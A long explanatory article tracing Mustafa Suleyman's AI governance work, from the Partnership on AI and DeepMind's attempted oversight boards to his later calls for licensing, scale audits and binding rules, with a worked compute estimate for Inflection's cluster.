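# Mustafa Suleyman's move from industry self-governance to binding AI rules and an international safety panel

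## Suleyman and the Partnership on AI, founded in 2016

Mustafa Suleyman is a British technology executive who co-founded the London artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory DeepMind in 2010. He has since backed four kinds of AI oversight: an industry body, company boards with outside members, binding law and an international scientific panel. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. According to 80,000 Hours' *Getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, he left DeepMind in 2019 for a policy role at Google's parent company, then left Google in 2022 to start Inflection AI, a chatbot company, with the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman. He became chief executive of Microsoft AI in 2024, according to Masters of Scale's *Is AI a new species?*, and still held the job in September 2026, when Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reported his call for the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety.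 For nearly all of the time since 2010, he has worked for companies that his proposals would have covered.

### Four kinds of oversight

Self-governance means rules and oversight that companies set for themselves, with no legal penalty for breaking them. For example, a company might label AI-made video because an industry body advises it to, and it can stop at any time. Voluntary commitments are promises that companies make publicly to a government, without legal enforcement. Amazon and other companies made such commitments to the White House in July 2023. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to Amazon to ask what it had done about them.

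Binding regulation imposes duties that a public authority can enforce, such as the duty to report serious AI incidents under the European Union's AI Act. A scientific panel has no power over companies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the usual model for such a panel, assesses published climate research for governments and does no research of its own.

In practice the categories overlap. The EU's act comes with a Code of Practice that is formally voluntary, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the European Commission intends to focus its enforcement on whether the companies that signed the code follow it. The Partnership on AI, the first of Suleyman's projects to reach the public, is clearly a form of self-governance.

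### Founders, money and board

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google (with DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft announced a non-profit called the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. Research scientists at the five companies had been discussing the idea for about a year, according to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016). Suleyman became interim co-chair with Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond.

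The founders pledged an undisclosed sum to the Partnership on AI over several years, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. Horvitz told Xconomy that the organisation would nonetheless be "fiercely independent". Its funding later came from for-profit members' dues and foundation grants, according to the Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Under the current policy, described in the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, its main corporate funding comes from charitable donations that donors cannot earmark. This stops a company from paying for a particular study and expecting a particular answer, but it does less to reduce the organisation's general dependence on corporate money, because donors can still stop giving.

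The original board had ten seats. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, reported that each of the five companies had one, with DeepMind filling Google's, and that the other five were for academics and non-profits. Apple and six non-profit directors joined early in 2017, bringing the total to twelve, and Google and DeepMind now take turns in a single seat. The bylaws require equal numbers from companies and non-profits. The directors approve the general research strategy and every membership application, but they do not decide the conclusions of individual projects. On paper, neither the companies nor the non-profits can outvote the other group, so a proposal that all the corporate directors oppose cannot win a majority.

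In May 2017 the Partnership announced 22 new members, eight companies and fourteen non-profits (eBay, *Partnership on AI Strengthens its Network of Partners and Announce First Initiatives*). One of the fourteen, the research institute Data & Society (2017), listed the seven "thematic pillars" of the planned work. The first was the safety of AI systems in settings where a failure could be fatal, and the second was their fairness, openness and accountability. The next four dealt with how people and AI systems work together, AI's effects on jobs and the economy, its wider effects on society, and its use for the public benefit. The seventh was a catch-all for special projects.

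Working groups took up the labour, fairness and safety-critical topics first. Each had one co-chair from a company and one from a non-profit.

At its launch, the Partnership on AI stated that it "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". In April 2018 its executive director, Terah Lyons, told a House subcommittee that the Partnership was not a lobbying organisation but did intend to be "a resource to policymakers", including on policies for how AI is built and used (Lyons, 2018, *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*).

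### From draft to publication: the statement on pretrial risk scores

*The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), published in The Intercept, gives the most detailed account of how the Partnership produced a piece of guidance. Its author, Rodrigo Ochigame, a critic of the Partnership, drew on experience as a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, a member organisation. The guidance concerned software that scores defendants for risk so that a court can decide whom to hold in jail before trial.

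In November 2018, seven months after the testimony to Congress, the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement for the Judicial Council of California. S.B. 10, a state penal reform bill, abolished cash bail, expanded the use of risk scores in pretrial decisions, and required the council to address implicit bias in the scoring tools. The staff wrote that they saw "room to impact this legislation". Ochigame acknowledges that such work may not meet the legal threshold for lobbying.

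In December, Ochigame and three colleagues objected to a draft. Their research had led them to oppose the tools outright. The scores typically rest on records of arrests, convictions and imprisonment, which Ochigame considers poor proxies for how a person behaves. One colleague complained that the draft legitimised the tools by presenting the problem as a technical one that better data could solve. After the staff revised it, the final text still centred on minimum requirements for responsible use, on matters such as sampling bias, user training and record-keeping, but added that many experts believe no one can justly be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing.

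So members outside the companies could change the wording. Ochigame thinks the companies gave up little by conceding this, because none of the big firms in the Partnership sold pretrial scoring tools. Other evidence makes the Partnership look tougher. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020) described the Partnership as opposed to algorithms in pretrial risk assessment, and that year the Partnership stated in the title of a paper that PATTERN, a risk tool in use in federal prisons, should not be used.

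Members face no consequences for ignoring the guidance. The published terms of membership require an application, board approval and, for companies, an annual contribution, but they set no penalty for disregarding a recommendation. The pretrial statement is a poor test of this because it was addressed to a state council. The Synthetic Media Framework of 2023, on AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio and video, applies directly to what members sell. It began with ten supporters, according to the Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership*, and in 2024 sixteen organisations, among them OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and the BBC, reported on how they had adopted it. The organisations were describing their own conduct, and no rule required companies to take part.

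Public embarrassment might have partly substituted for a penalty, but outsiders had little information. In 2016 the founders promised to publish details of all discussions and meetings, eWeek reported. Four years later, VentureBeat found that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a policy paper.

### What Suleyman asked of the Partnership and of governments

Suleyman presented the Partnership as a way to make AI companies more open. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) called for "new models of open collaboration and accountability" and said the group would formulate best practices on hard ethical questions. He also wanted to make it easier for people in other fields to understand and assess the laboratories' work. In a statement reprinted in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016), he called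 the group "a huge step forward" because it would let rival AI teams share what they had learned. He did not mention governments in his announcement. In *Partnership on AI*, a letter to prospective members, Horvitz and Suleyman promised "a place for open critique and reflection" and mentioned policy makers once, among the people they hoped to bring together.

Over the next two years he said more about government. *Fair AI needs a fair society. How do we deliver?* (Asad and Suleyman, 2017), a guest essay published in October 2017, argued that good results would come only if society worked out together how to "use, govern and control these systems". He wanted government to be one of several parties in that discussion. In November he lectured on how to hold technology companies accountable at the RSA, a British society concerned with social reform. The society advertised the lecture as offering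 new ways to make technology serve economic and social justice (RSA, 2017).

Suleyman's January 2018 *WIRED* article, *DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman*, stayed close to the Partnership's approach (Suleyman, 2018). He predicted that AI ethics and safety would become one of the year's most pressing fields of research, and asked for new ways of making decisions that included the public directly. He praised the Partnership for letting technologists and activists take part "on an equal footing", and did not call for legislation in the article.

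Suleyman (2018) went further in a speech to the United Nations that year, telling delegates that powerful AI systems needed "new, real-time forms of representative oversight". He wanted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to include digital rights, and he proposed "binding principles to ban unethical uses like lethal autonomous weapons", which he called an urgent priority. So he already supported binding rules in 2018, at least to forbid certain uses of AI. But he proposed no duties for the companies that build AI, such as having to hold a licence or submit to inspection by a regulator.

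That September, he reused much of the same text in an article for *The Economist*, *AI offers a unique opportunity for social progress* (Suleyman, 2018). The article kept the digital rights and the demand that institutions "guarantee ethical outcomes from those in power", but it left out the strongest lines, which called for a binding ban and representative oversight. An editor may have cut them for space, so the omission is not good evidence that he had changed his mind. It does suggest that binding law was not yet the centre of his case.

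Suleyman gave government a smaller role when he spoke about industry practice. At a Bloomberg conference in Paris in 2018, while Google staff were protesting against the company's work on military drone imagery, he said Silicon Valley must stop "tossing half-baked things over the fence", according to the Daily Herald's *Silicon Valley must consider tech ethics, DeepMind co-founder says*. He argued that companies should test products more thoroughly before release, and that governments could help by creating sandboxes, which are contained settings or data sets for trying out algorithms. He also dismissed Elon Musk's warnings that AI might destroy humanity as "far-fetched to say the least" and a distraction from the ordinary harms of existing systems. His concerns at the time were biased policing, surveillance and weapons, which helps to explain why he asked for bans on uses but said nothing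 about controls on the most capable models.

### The critics and the replies

Doubts about the non-profits' influence arose almost from the start. When the human rights and privacy groups joined in 2017, Xconomy asked in *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017) how much influence they would have over matters that affected the companies' business interests.

Ochigame's answer was very little, and the argument extends well beyond the Partnership. Ochigame argued that technology companies can accept having no law, or a mild law that requires technical adjustments such as bias tests, but resist laws that restrict or ban a profitable product. On this view, talk of "ethical AI" suits the companies because it keeps the discussion on principles and adjustments, and the universities and charities that take part make it respectable. In the main example, facial recognition,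 Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a bill built around tests and similar adjustments while campaigners elsewhere sought bans.

The pattern does appear in that case, but the claim that ethics bodies held off legislation is harder to support. San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville all banned facial recognition in 2019, when corporate ethics programmes were flourishing. One of Ochigame's colleagues also wrote that no non-profit had "any power" in the Partnership, which is an overstatement, since half of its board came from non-profits.

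Lyons had defended the Partnership on this point in her testimony, more than a year before the article came out, saying that members contribute to its decisions but "never individually dictate" them. Her defence addresses the worry that one company might give orders, but not Ochigame's worry that five companies with similar interests could steer the Partnership without any one of them doing so.

Suleyman seems to have shared part of the criticism. Ochigame writes that in January 2019 Suleyman met Joichi Ito, then the Media Lab's director, and several of the lab's researchers. Suleyman and Ito discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort, though both said they had begun with nobler intentions. Ito had written beforehand that Suleyman meant the Partnership to be "much more substantive". This is one participant's recollection, and Suleyman did not respond to The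 Intercept's request for comment. If it is accurate, Suleyman, one of the Partnership's two founding co-chairs, had serious doubts about it less than two and a half years after launching it.

The best-known departure was that of Access Now, an international digital rights group, in October 2020. It had joined about a year earlier with stated reservations. Its *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* called ethical principles a first step that needed binding safeguards alongside them. In its resignation letter, Access Now described a shrinking role for civil society. It "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" or got them to consult civil society systematically. The group also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric tools for mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership would never endorse one.

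By then more than half of the Partnership's 100-odd members were non-profits, but it worked by consensus, and its members disagreed about facial recognition. Some, such as the American Civil Liberties Union, were backing bans on the technology, while Amazon and Microsoft, also members, sold it. The Partnership could not side with either camp, so it published an educational resource on facial recognition without taking a position on its use.

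Lyons replied through VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She said it decided case by case where it could have the most effect on facial recognition. She cited Facebook's and Microsoft's part in a contest to detect deepfakes as evidence of progress, along with changes inside other companies that she declined to name. Access Now has the stronger case, at least on the record as of 2020. Joining a research contest requires little of a company. Amazon and Microsoft did suspend sales of facial recognition to American police that June, but they announced it during mass protests over racial justice.

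### The tenth year

Later events partly support Lyons's plea for patience. According to the Partnership's own timeline, Google DeepMind adopted its recommendations on data enrichment work, such as the labelling of training data, in 2022. Meta cited its publication norms the same year when it released the language model OPT-175B. Both companies followed the advice voluntarily. The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership launched in 2020, holds more than 1,000 reports of AI failures.

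The Partnership has also moved closer to government than its founders said they intended. It held its first policy forum in 2023, and in 2025 it helped draft the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act.

The encyclopedia article *Partnership on AI* reports that the Partnership had 126 partner organisations in 16 countries in 2024. In 2026, its tenth year, it adopted a strategic plan for 2027 to 2031, centred on trust in the AI value chain, and scheduled a partner forum in Geneva alongside the UN's AI for Good summit. In its anniversary plans, the Partnership comes close to conceding Access Now's complaint, writing that the coming decade "requires not just commitments, but evidence that they're being kept". To supply that evidence, it is setting up a public Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations can report their actions and results, and an annual report to assess whether those actions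 have any real-world effect. A working group that includes people from outside the membership will guide the report's methods. Organisations report to the hub by invitation, and companies may decline.

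## Oversight boards at DeepMind and Google, 2014 to 2019

Alongside the industry-wide Partnership on AI, Suleyman also tried to bring outsiders into decisions at his own company. He told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that this had taken up a huge amount of his decade at DeepMind and had been "a pretty painful exercise". The attempts began with a condition DeepMind's founders set when they sold the company.

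### The safety board in the sale to Google

DeepMind's founders had some bargaining power in 2014. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, Facebook offered more money than Google, and Elon Musk also wanted to buy DeepMind. Suleyman said the founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale. The reviewer describes him as the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for such a board.

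Some of the terms became public in 2019, when *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to a summary by the technology site 9to5Google, the agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. It also gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI roughly as capable as the human mind, that DeepMind created. Futurism, another technology site, cited the same article and wrote that the board was controlled by Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, and his original team, not by Google. DeepMind declined to name the board's members.

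Control of AGI would have been an enormous power, but DeepMind had not built AGI, and the clause did not address concerns about how Google might use DeepMind's ordinary research in the meantime. Because the board's membership was secret, outsiders could not check whether the board was independent or doing anything.

Mallaby (2026) reports in *The Infinity Machine* that the safety board met once, in August 2015, at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and Reid Hoffman attended and heard DeepMind's plans. By the end of the year both were backing OpenAI, a new rival laboratory. Hassabis was furious because he had invited them in good faith and believed they had used what they learned against him.

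It isn't clear how much difference the meeting made. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby traced Musk's part in OpenAI to his failure to buy DeepMind the year before and to a suggestion from Sam Altman, who became OpenAI's chief executive. Musk might well have started a competitor even without the meeting. But the episode showed that boards of this kind are difficult to staff, because outsiders who know enough about AI to question a laboratory's plans often have interests in the field themselves.

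Suleyman saw the same difficulty in letting university researchers examine a company's models. A doctoral student who learns a laboratory's secrets may soon join a competitor. He preferred security consultants, who lose business if they leak a client's information but can still state publicly whether the client meets a standard.

### The 3-3-3 board and the global interest company

DeepMind's founders next looked for a more permanent arrangement. Mallaby describes a proposed "3-3-3" board, with three seats for DeepMind, three for Alphabet (Google's parent company since 2015) and three for independent members. If the board decided by simple majority, a proposal would need five votes, so neither company could act alone and the independents would settle any dispute between them. But DeepMind and Alphabet would have six votes together, so the independents could not stop anything both companies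 wanted.

The founders also wanted to turn DeepMind into a global interest company. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that it would have been a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that has no shareholders and is common among charities. It would have had a legal duty to consider everyone with a stake in its decisions, and a charter setting out an ethics and safety mission for developing AGI. It could have spent a large share of its income on scientific and social projects.

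Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist who wrote a separate book about DeepMind and OpenAI, gave a similar account in the interview *The Race for AI Supremacy* (Hendrix, 2024). She compared the planned organisation to a UN body or a non-governmental organisation, governed by an ethics board of eminent people. DeepMind approached Barack Obama, Al Gore, and people connected with the UN and various universities. Some agreed to join, though Olson did not say which.

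The legal form mattered because shareholders can normally replace a company's directors. A DeepMind without shareholders would have been much harder for Alphabet to overrule. It would still have needed a lot of money, and the plan looked less secure on funding.

Mallaby reports that DeepMind set a fundraising target of $5 billion and that Hoffman, whose role in OpenAI had angered Hassabis, pledged $1 billion. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Google was by then spending nearly $1 billion a year on DeepMind's research. At that rate, $5 billion would have lasted about five years, and Hoffman's pledge about one. A 2018 term sheet outlined a deal in which Google would provide $15 billion over ten years.

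That would have come to $1.5 billion a year, about 50% more than Google was already spending. It would also have left DeepMind dependent on Google. Google would have lost formal control but kept strong informal influence if DeepMind ever needed to renegotiate or wanted more computing power than the deal covered. The separation never happened, so nobody found out whether the charter could have withstood that pressure.

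### DeepMind Health's reviewers and the Royal Free

In July 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of unpaid Independent Reviewers, chaired by the former MP Julian Huppert, to examine its health division's work with British hospitals. The reviewers could commission audits but had no power to stop a project. They published annual reports, which the public could use to judge the panel's work.

The division's most serious problem came from an agreement DeepMind made before the panel existed. In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust began giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients, which DeepMind used to test Streams, an app that alerts doctors to acute kidney injury. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act, partly because it had not adequately told patients how it would use their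 records.

The Commissioner had the trust sign an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis for the work, assess its effect on privacy and commission an audit, but she did not issue a fine. Her finding was against the trust, not DeepMind, as the trust was legally responsible for the data. Suleyman and Dominic King, the division's clinical lead, still admitted in response that DeepMind had underestimated the complexity of the health service and of its rules on patient data.

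The regulator took well over a year to act after the hospital began sharing the records. But she could apply a legal standard that neither the hospital nor DeepMind had written, and neither could close her office. DeepMind's reviewers lacked that protection. In November 2018 the company announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and the panel was disbanded.

### Google's external council

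Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*. The council was meant to help the company apply its AI principles. Bergen (2019) wrote in *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* that Google had adopted these principles in 2018, after an employee revolt forced it to retreat from a military contract.

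The members of Google's AI council included economists, philosophers, policymakers and technologists. They were to meet four times a year and write reports with feedback on Google's AI projects, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member*. The planned subjects included AI's usefulness to authoritarian states, algorithms that treat groups unequally, and military work, according to Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019).

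Suleyman said he had spent two years trying to get the council started. He acknowledged that it could not block a technology or investigate beyond its remit, and that it depended on what Google and DeepMind chose to show it. He still considered it an important first step towards outside scrutiny.

Two appointments caused trouble. Dyan Gibbens ran Trumbull, which developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, and thousands of Google employees had recently protested against their employer's work on drone imagery for the US Air Force. The appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, caused much more anger.

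On 1 April a group of employees published an open letter calling for James's removal. Citing several of her tweets, they described her views as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", Fortune (2019) reported. They wrote that Google, by appointing her, had shown that it cared more about "proximity to power" than about the welfare of immigrants and of trans and other LGBTQ people. Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outside experts and advocates signed the letter, according to Common Dreams (2019). Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher, praised them for rejecting "ethics-washing that makes room for bigotry".

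The council was going to discuss algorithms that treat some groups worse than others, and employees did not want James advising on harm to people whose rights she opposed. They also saw the appointment as a political favour to a group close to the Trump administration.

Suleyman called the protest "a complete travesty". He accepted that James's past remarks were "quite serious", but said that people building AI have to learn to sit down with those they fundamentally disagree with. Citing polling figures from memory, he said 40% of Americans thought trans rights were moving too quickly and 30% wanted abortion to be illegal. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that sharing power with the wider world would mean giving influence to people whose views offended Google's staff even more.

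This is a good argument about any body that claims to represent the public, but it is a weaker defence of this council because Google picked every member. A conservative or a philosopher chosen by Google's management does not give other conservatives or philosophers a say in how Google runs.

Suleyman's account also leaves out Google's employees. He blamed "some people on Twitter and elsewhere" and campaigns on university campuses, but the petition came from Google staff. They were arguably a better check on the company than the council would have been, because in 2018 they had made Google retreat from a military contract, which the council would have had no power to do.

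His figures do not match the reports from the time. He recalled that the council had nine members and lost half of them in a week, with three resigning before James stood down. Press reports in 2019 consistently said it had eight members. They named one who resigned, Alessandro Acquisti, a professor of information technology and public policy. Others may have told Google privately that they wanted to leave. In its statement, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*, Google gave no number of members or resignations and said only that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment".

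In Suleyman's version, the council collapsed because its members left. According to press reports, Google closed it on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, while employees were still demanding James's removal. Google could have replaced her or defended keeping her, but instead it promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

### Why Alphabet kept control of DeepMind

According to Suleyman, the council's failure also ended the plan for a global interest company. He says Alphabet's executives saw the uproar, expected the same from an independent DeepMind, and "just got cold feet". But in Mallaby's account, Google was already opposing the separation in late 2016 because AI had become central to its business.

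The dates support Mallaby's account, since Google's resistance began more than two years before the council was publicly known and the negotiations continued after it collapsed. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021, two years after the council closed. The founders had argued that no single company should control such powerful technology. Google told them that a non-profit structure made no sense after the money it had put into DeepMind.

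The 2018 term sheet is the best evidence for Suleyman's account, because a parent company that has firmly decided to keep a subsidiary doesn't usually negotiate a figure for funding its independence. Google may have been negotiating mainly to stop the founders from leaving, or some of its executives may have been open to a deal. If they were, a public fiasco a few months later would have helped those who opposed one. Suleyman's account may therefore explain why a deal that looked possible in 2018 became less likely in 2019.

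Mallaby's account better explains why the talks were so difficult from the start and why Alphabet did not return to the idea once the fuss had died down. Google could have avoided another row by choosing a different board, but giving up DeepMind would have meant losing control of research that was becoming more valuable to its business every year. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to speed up its work and avoid falling behind in AI (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*).

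Suleyman's and Mallaby's accounts both have weaknesses. Suleyman took part in the events but was speaking from memory four years later. He had also left DeepMind about sixteen months before the talks ended, so he may not have seen the last stage firsthand. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, which could have tilted the story in Hassabis's favour, although he also spoke to about a hundred other people. The interviews probably did not have that effect on this subject, since Mallaby says Hassabis disliked the chapter on his attempts to leave Google.

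The LessWrong reviewer partly blames Suleyman, who in the reviewer's opinion lacked the political skill for the role he wanted. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hassabis, whose colleagues nicknamed him "the Jedi" for his powers of persuasion, also wanted independence and failed to get it. Suleyman's own summary of his years of trying to add outside oversight, "Naturally, power doesn't want that," is close to Mallaby's view.

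He still saw some value in company structures. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he cited public benefit corporations, of which Inflection was one, as evidence that AI companies were taking precautions. Directors of these corporations must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, but the corporations still have shareholders, so the structure is a much milder reform than the one he had wanted for DeepMind. By 2023 he was also calling for binding regulation.

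When Wiblin asked what laboratories could realistically do to get more input from society, Suleyman replied, "I'm really stuck." He recalled that the philosopher Toby Ord had visited DeepMind almost every week for years. Suleyman had liked having Ord there, but did not think the visits were "a practical oversight mechanism".

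## The binding rules Suleyman has asked for since 2023

In September 2023, four years after Google closed its external council, Suleyman published *The Coming Wave*, a book on AI and synthetic biology written with Michael Bhaskar. By then he was running Inflection, which had about 40 staff and more than a billion dollars of investment. He told 80,000 Hours that most of the threats he described were "things that the nation-state has to address", and that a company like his could do little about problems such as misinformation. "I've long been an advocate of regulation," he said. He had asked governments to ban autonomous weapons in 2018, and he now also wanted laws that would apply to Inflection.

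### Why he wanted governments involved

Suleyman mainly feared that powerful AI would spread to too many people. If developers kept publishing every new generation of frontier models for anyone to download, he argued, small groups and perhaps individuals would gain "state-like powers". He compared this with social media, which gave ordinary users an audience only publishers used to reach, without the licensing and accountability most publishers had worked under. AI would go further, because a model could negotiate with suppliers, operate software or direct other AI systems on its user's behalf.

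Suleyman thinks most technologies eventually spread, however slowly they start. In *Containment for AI*, he writes that Carl Benz had sold only 69 cars eight years after inventing the first practical automobile, but that a little over a century later the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines.

He also thought no company could change the direction of AI by holding back. Governments want a strategic advantage, companies want profits and researchers want to publish, so "the entire ecosystem of creation defaults to production". This is a standard argument for legislation, because a developer that stops alone loses business to its rivals, whereas a legal duty applies to all of them at once, at least within one country.

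Suleyman also saw a danger in centralised power, and called its misuse, for example by an authoritarian government, "equally bad". A law that confined frontier models to a few firms would therefore reduce the other danger he described but could increase this one.

### Containment and the limits of regulation

In the book, Suleyman calls the solution containment. In a 2023 Marketplace interview, *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says*, he defined it as always being able to slow a technology down or even stop it. The book ends with ten steps towards containment, which he pictures as circles widening from a small group of specialists. Technical safety research comes first, then audits, then choke points such as the supply of advanced chips. Government action is sixth and international alliances are seventh, and the later steps depend on culture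 and public movements.

Suleyman (2023) wrote in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an extract from the book, that "regulation alone is not enough". According to Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman's The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI*, the book calls reliance on regulation "the classic pessimism-averse answer", meaning one that lets people avoid thinking about how bad things could get. Regulators write rules for dangers they can foresee, and the rules do not stop accidents or determined criminals. Countries also want both to restrain AI and to lead in it. His example was China, which had stricter draft rules for language models than any Western country, but Western defence officials had told him that its military programmes faced no meaningful limits.

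Mitcham and Fuchs (2024), reviewing the book, found it "ultimately unsatisfying" and called the policy proposals its most provocative and problematic part. They pointed to its chapter titles, which go from "Containment Is Not Possible" to "Containment Must Be Possible" and then to the ten steps. The complaint is partly fair, because Suleyman gives good reasons to think that each measure would be imperfect, and showing that containment is necessary does not show that ten imperfect measures would achieve it. As head of Microsoft AI, he still recommended the ten steps in an interview for Roland Berger's *AI and society*.

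### Licensing and the comparison with aircraft

Suleyman told Axios that governments should license powerful AI systems. He pointed to aviation, which he said had become "unbelievably safe" through "an extremely strict licensing regime". An aviation regulator approves the design of an airliner before it can carry passengers, licenses the pilots, and can ground every aircraft of that type after a crash. Under a similar system for AI, a developer would have to show a regulator its test results before training or releasing a model above a certain level. The regulator could refuse permission, attach conditions to it, or withdraw it later.

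He also suggested applying the reasoning behind chip export controls domestically, to limit who develops the most powerful AI. That would give a licensing body something physical to check, because a building full of processors is harder to hide than software.

The comparison with aircraft is weaker than it looks, judging by the book's own nine questions about how hard a technology is to contain. These include whether the technology has many uses, is physical, is falling in price and brings a military advantage. Airliners are expensive physical objects with a narrow purpose, while AI has countless uses and consists largely of software that keeps getting cheaper to run. The main point in favour of control is that training depends on specialised chips from a few suppliers. Licensing should therefore work best while a frontier model still needs a huge cluster of these chips, and less well as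 the same capability becomes cheaper.

Suleyman said he would "rather we act too early and slow down some innovation". He saw no real harm from AI at that stage, but expected to welcome government involvement once models were 100 times larger than the frontier models of 2023. He told 80,000 Hours that Inflection would reach that size within 18 months, so by his estimate governments had until about March 2025 to act.

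### Audits, weapons and elections

When Wiblin asked which commitments should become compulsory for all major laboratories, Suleyman named scale audits first: "What size is your latest model?" Size could mean either the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, or training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

Another of his remarks shows why a law should measure models by compute rather than parameters. He said that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and that three years later developers were getting similar capabilities from models with 1.5 or 2 billion. A register of parameters would have listed the newer models at about a hundredth of GPT-3's size. He added that total training compute had not fallen nearly as much.

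Next he wanted a framework for harmful capabilities, to stop models from coaching non-experts in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or ordinary bombs. He thought developers could remove much of the dangerous material before training and train the model to withhold the rest. He considered such capabilities "pretty easy to document", but a regulator would still have to choose a baseline, since a lot of the information is already on the web. Suleyman's test was whether a model adds a new risk. An examiner could apply it by comparing how far novices get with the model and with a search engine.

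He also wanted to keep AI out of electioneering. In his view, a chatbot should not tell users how to vote or even explain the difference between two candidates. He accepted that voters would lose some accurate and useful information, but preferred to "take it all off the table". This is the least developed of his demands. He listed it among the things the law should require, but the mechanism he described would be self-governance, with large providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google forbidding such use in their terms of service. He admitted that people could still use openly available models for campaigning, but hoped at least to make it harder and "a little bit more taboo".

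These demands went beyond what Inflection had promised. In July 2023 it was one of seven companies that made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, which included testing models inside and outside the company, protecting them against theft by insiders and letting outsiders report vulnerabilities. The testing was to cover biological and chemical risks, so Suleyman's limits on weapons would have turned an existing promise into a legal duty. But he described scale audits as one of the commitments that should become law, although the companies had promised to report their models' capabilities, not their size. The election ban was also new. He hoped the British government's AI safety summit that autumn would put some of the commitments, such as audits, "on a legislative path".

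### A scale audit of Inflection

Suleyman said outsiders could work out roughly what Inflection was training from the number of chips it owned, and he urged Google DeepMind to publish the compute behind its Gemini model. He expected Inflection to have 22,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running by December 2023. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% of that speed is a reasonable assumption. A training run of 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, would then use:

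22,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Inflection's cluster would have reached that threshold in about 13 days. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would have taken the cluster more than four months. A 90-day run would therefore have brought duties in Europe but fallen below the threshold in the American order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

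The exercise also shows why an audit should check a company's figures. Suleyman said Inflection was running 6,000 chips and adding 1,000 to 2,000 a month. At that rate it would have had roughly 10,000 to 14,000 by December, well short of the planned 22,000. His claim that Inflection's models would be 100 times larger than the current frontier within 18 months is even harder to reconcile with the plan. Outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and 22,000 chips running for the whole 18 months would have performed only about 20 times that many. An auditor would have had to ask him about the gap, though he may have been counting on more chips or comparing with a smaller model.

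### What is law in December 2026

The scale audit has come closest to becoming law. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission when a model meets the 10²⁵ threshold. They must also keep records of the model's parameters and training compute, which the Commission's AI Office can demand. The information goes to the regulator, so the public may never see it.

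Parts of Suleyman's demand on weapons are law too. The AI Act requires developers above the threshold to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its Code of Practice lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among them. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks, including this one. Both laws regulate how a company manages the risk, which is less strict than Suleyman's demand that this kind of help "just should not be possible".

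No Western government licenses frontier models the way it licenses aircraft. In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion. In practice this works much like a licence, but the authorities are mainly concerned with the content the models produce, including on politics.

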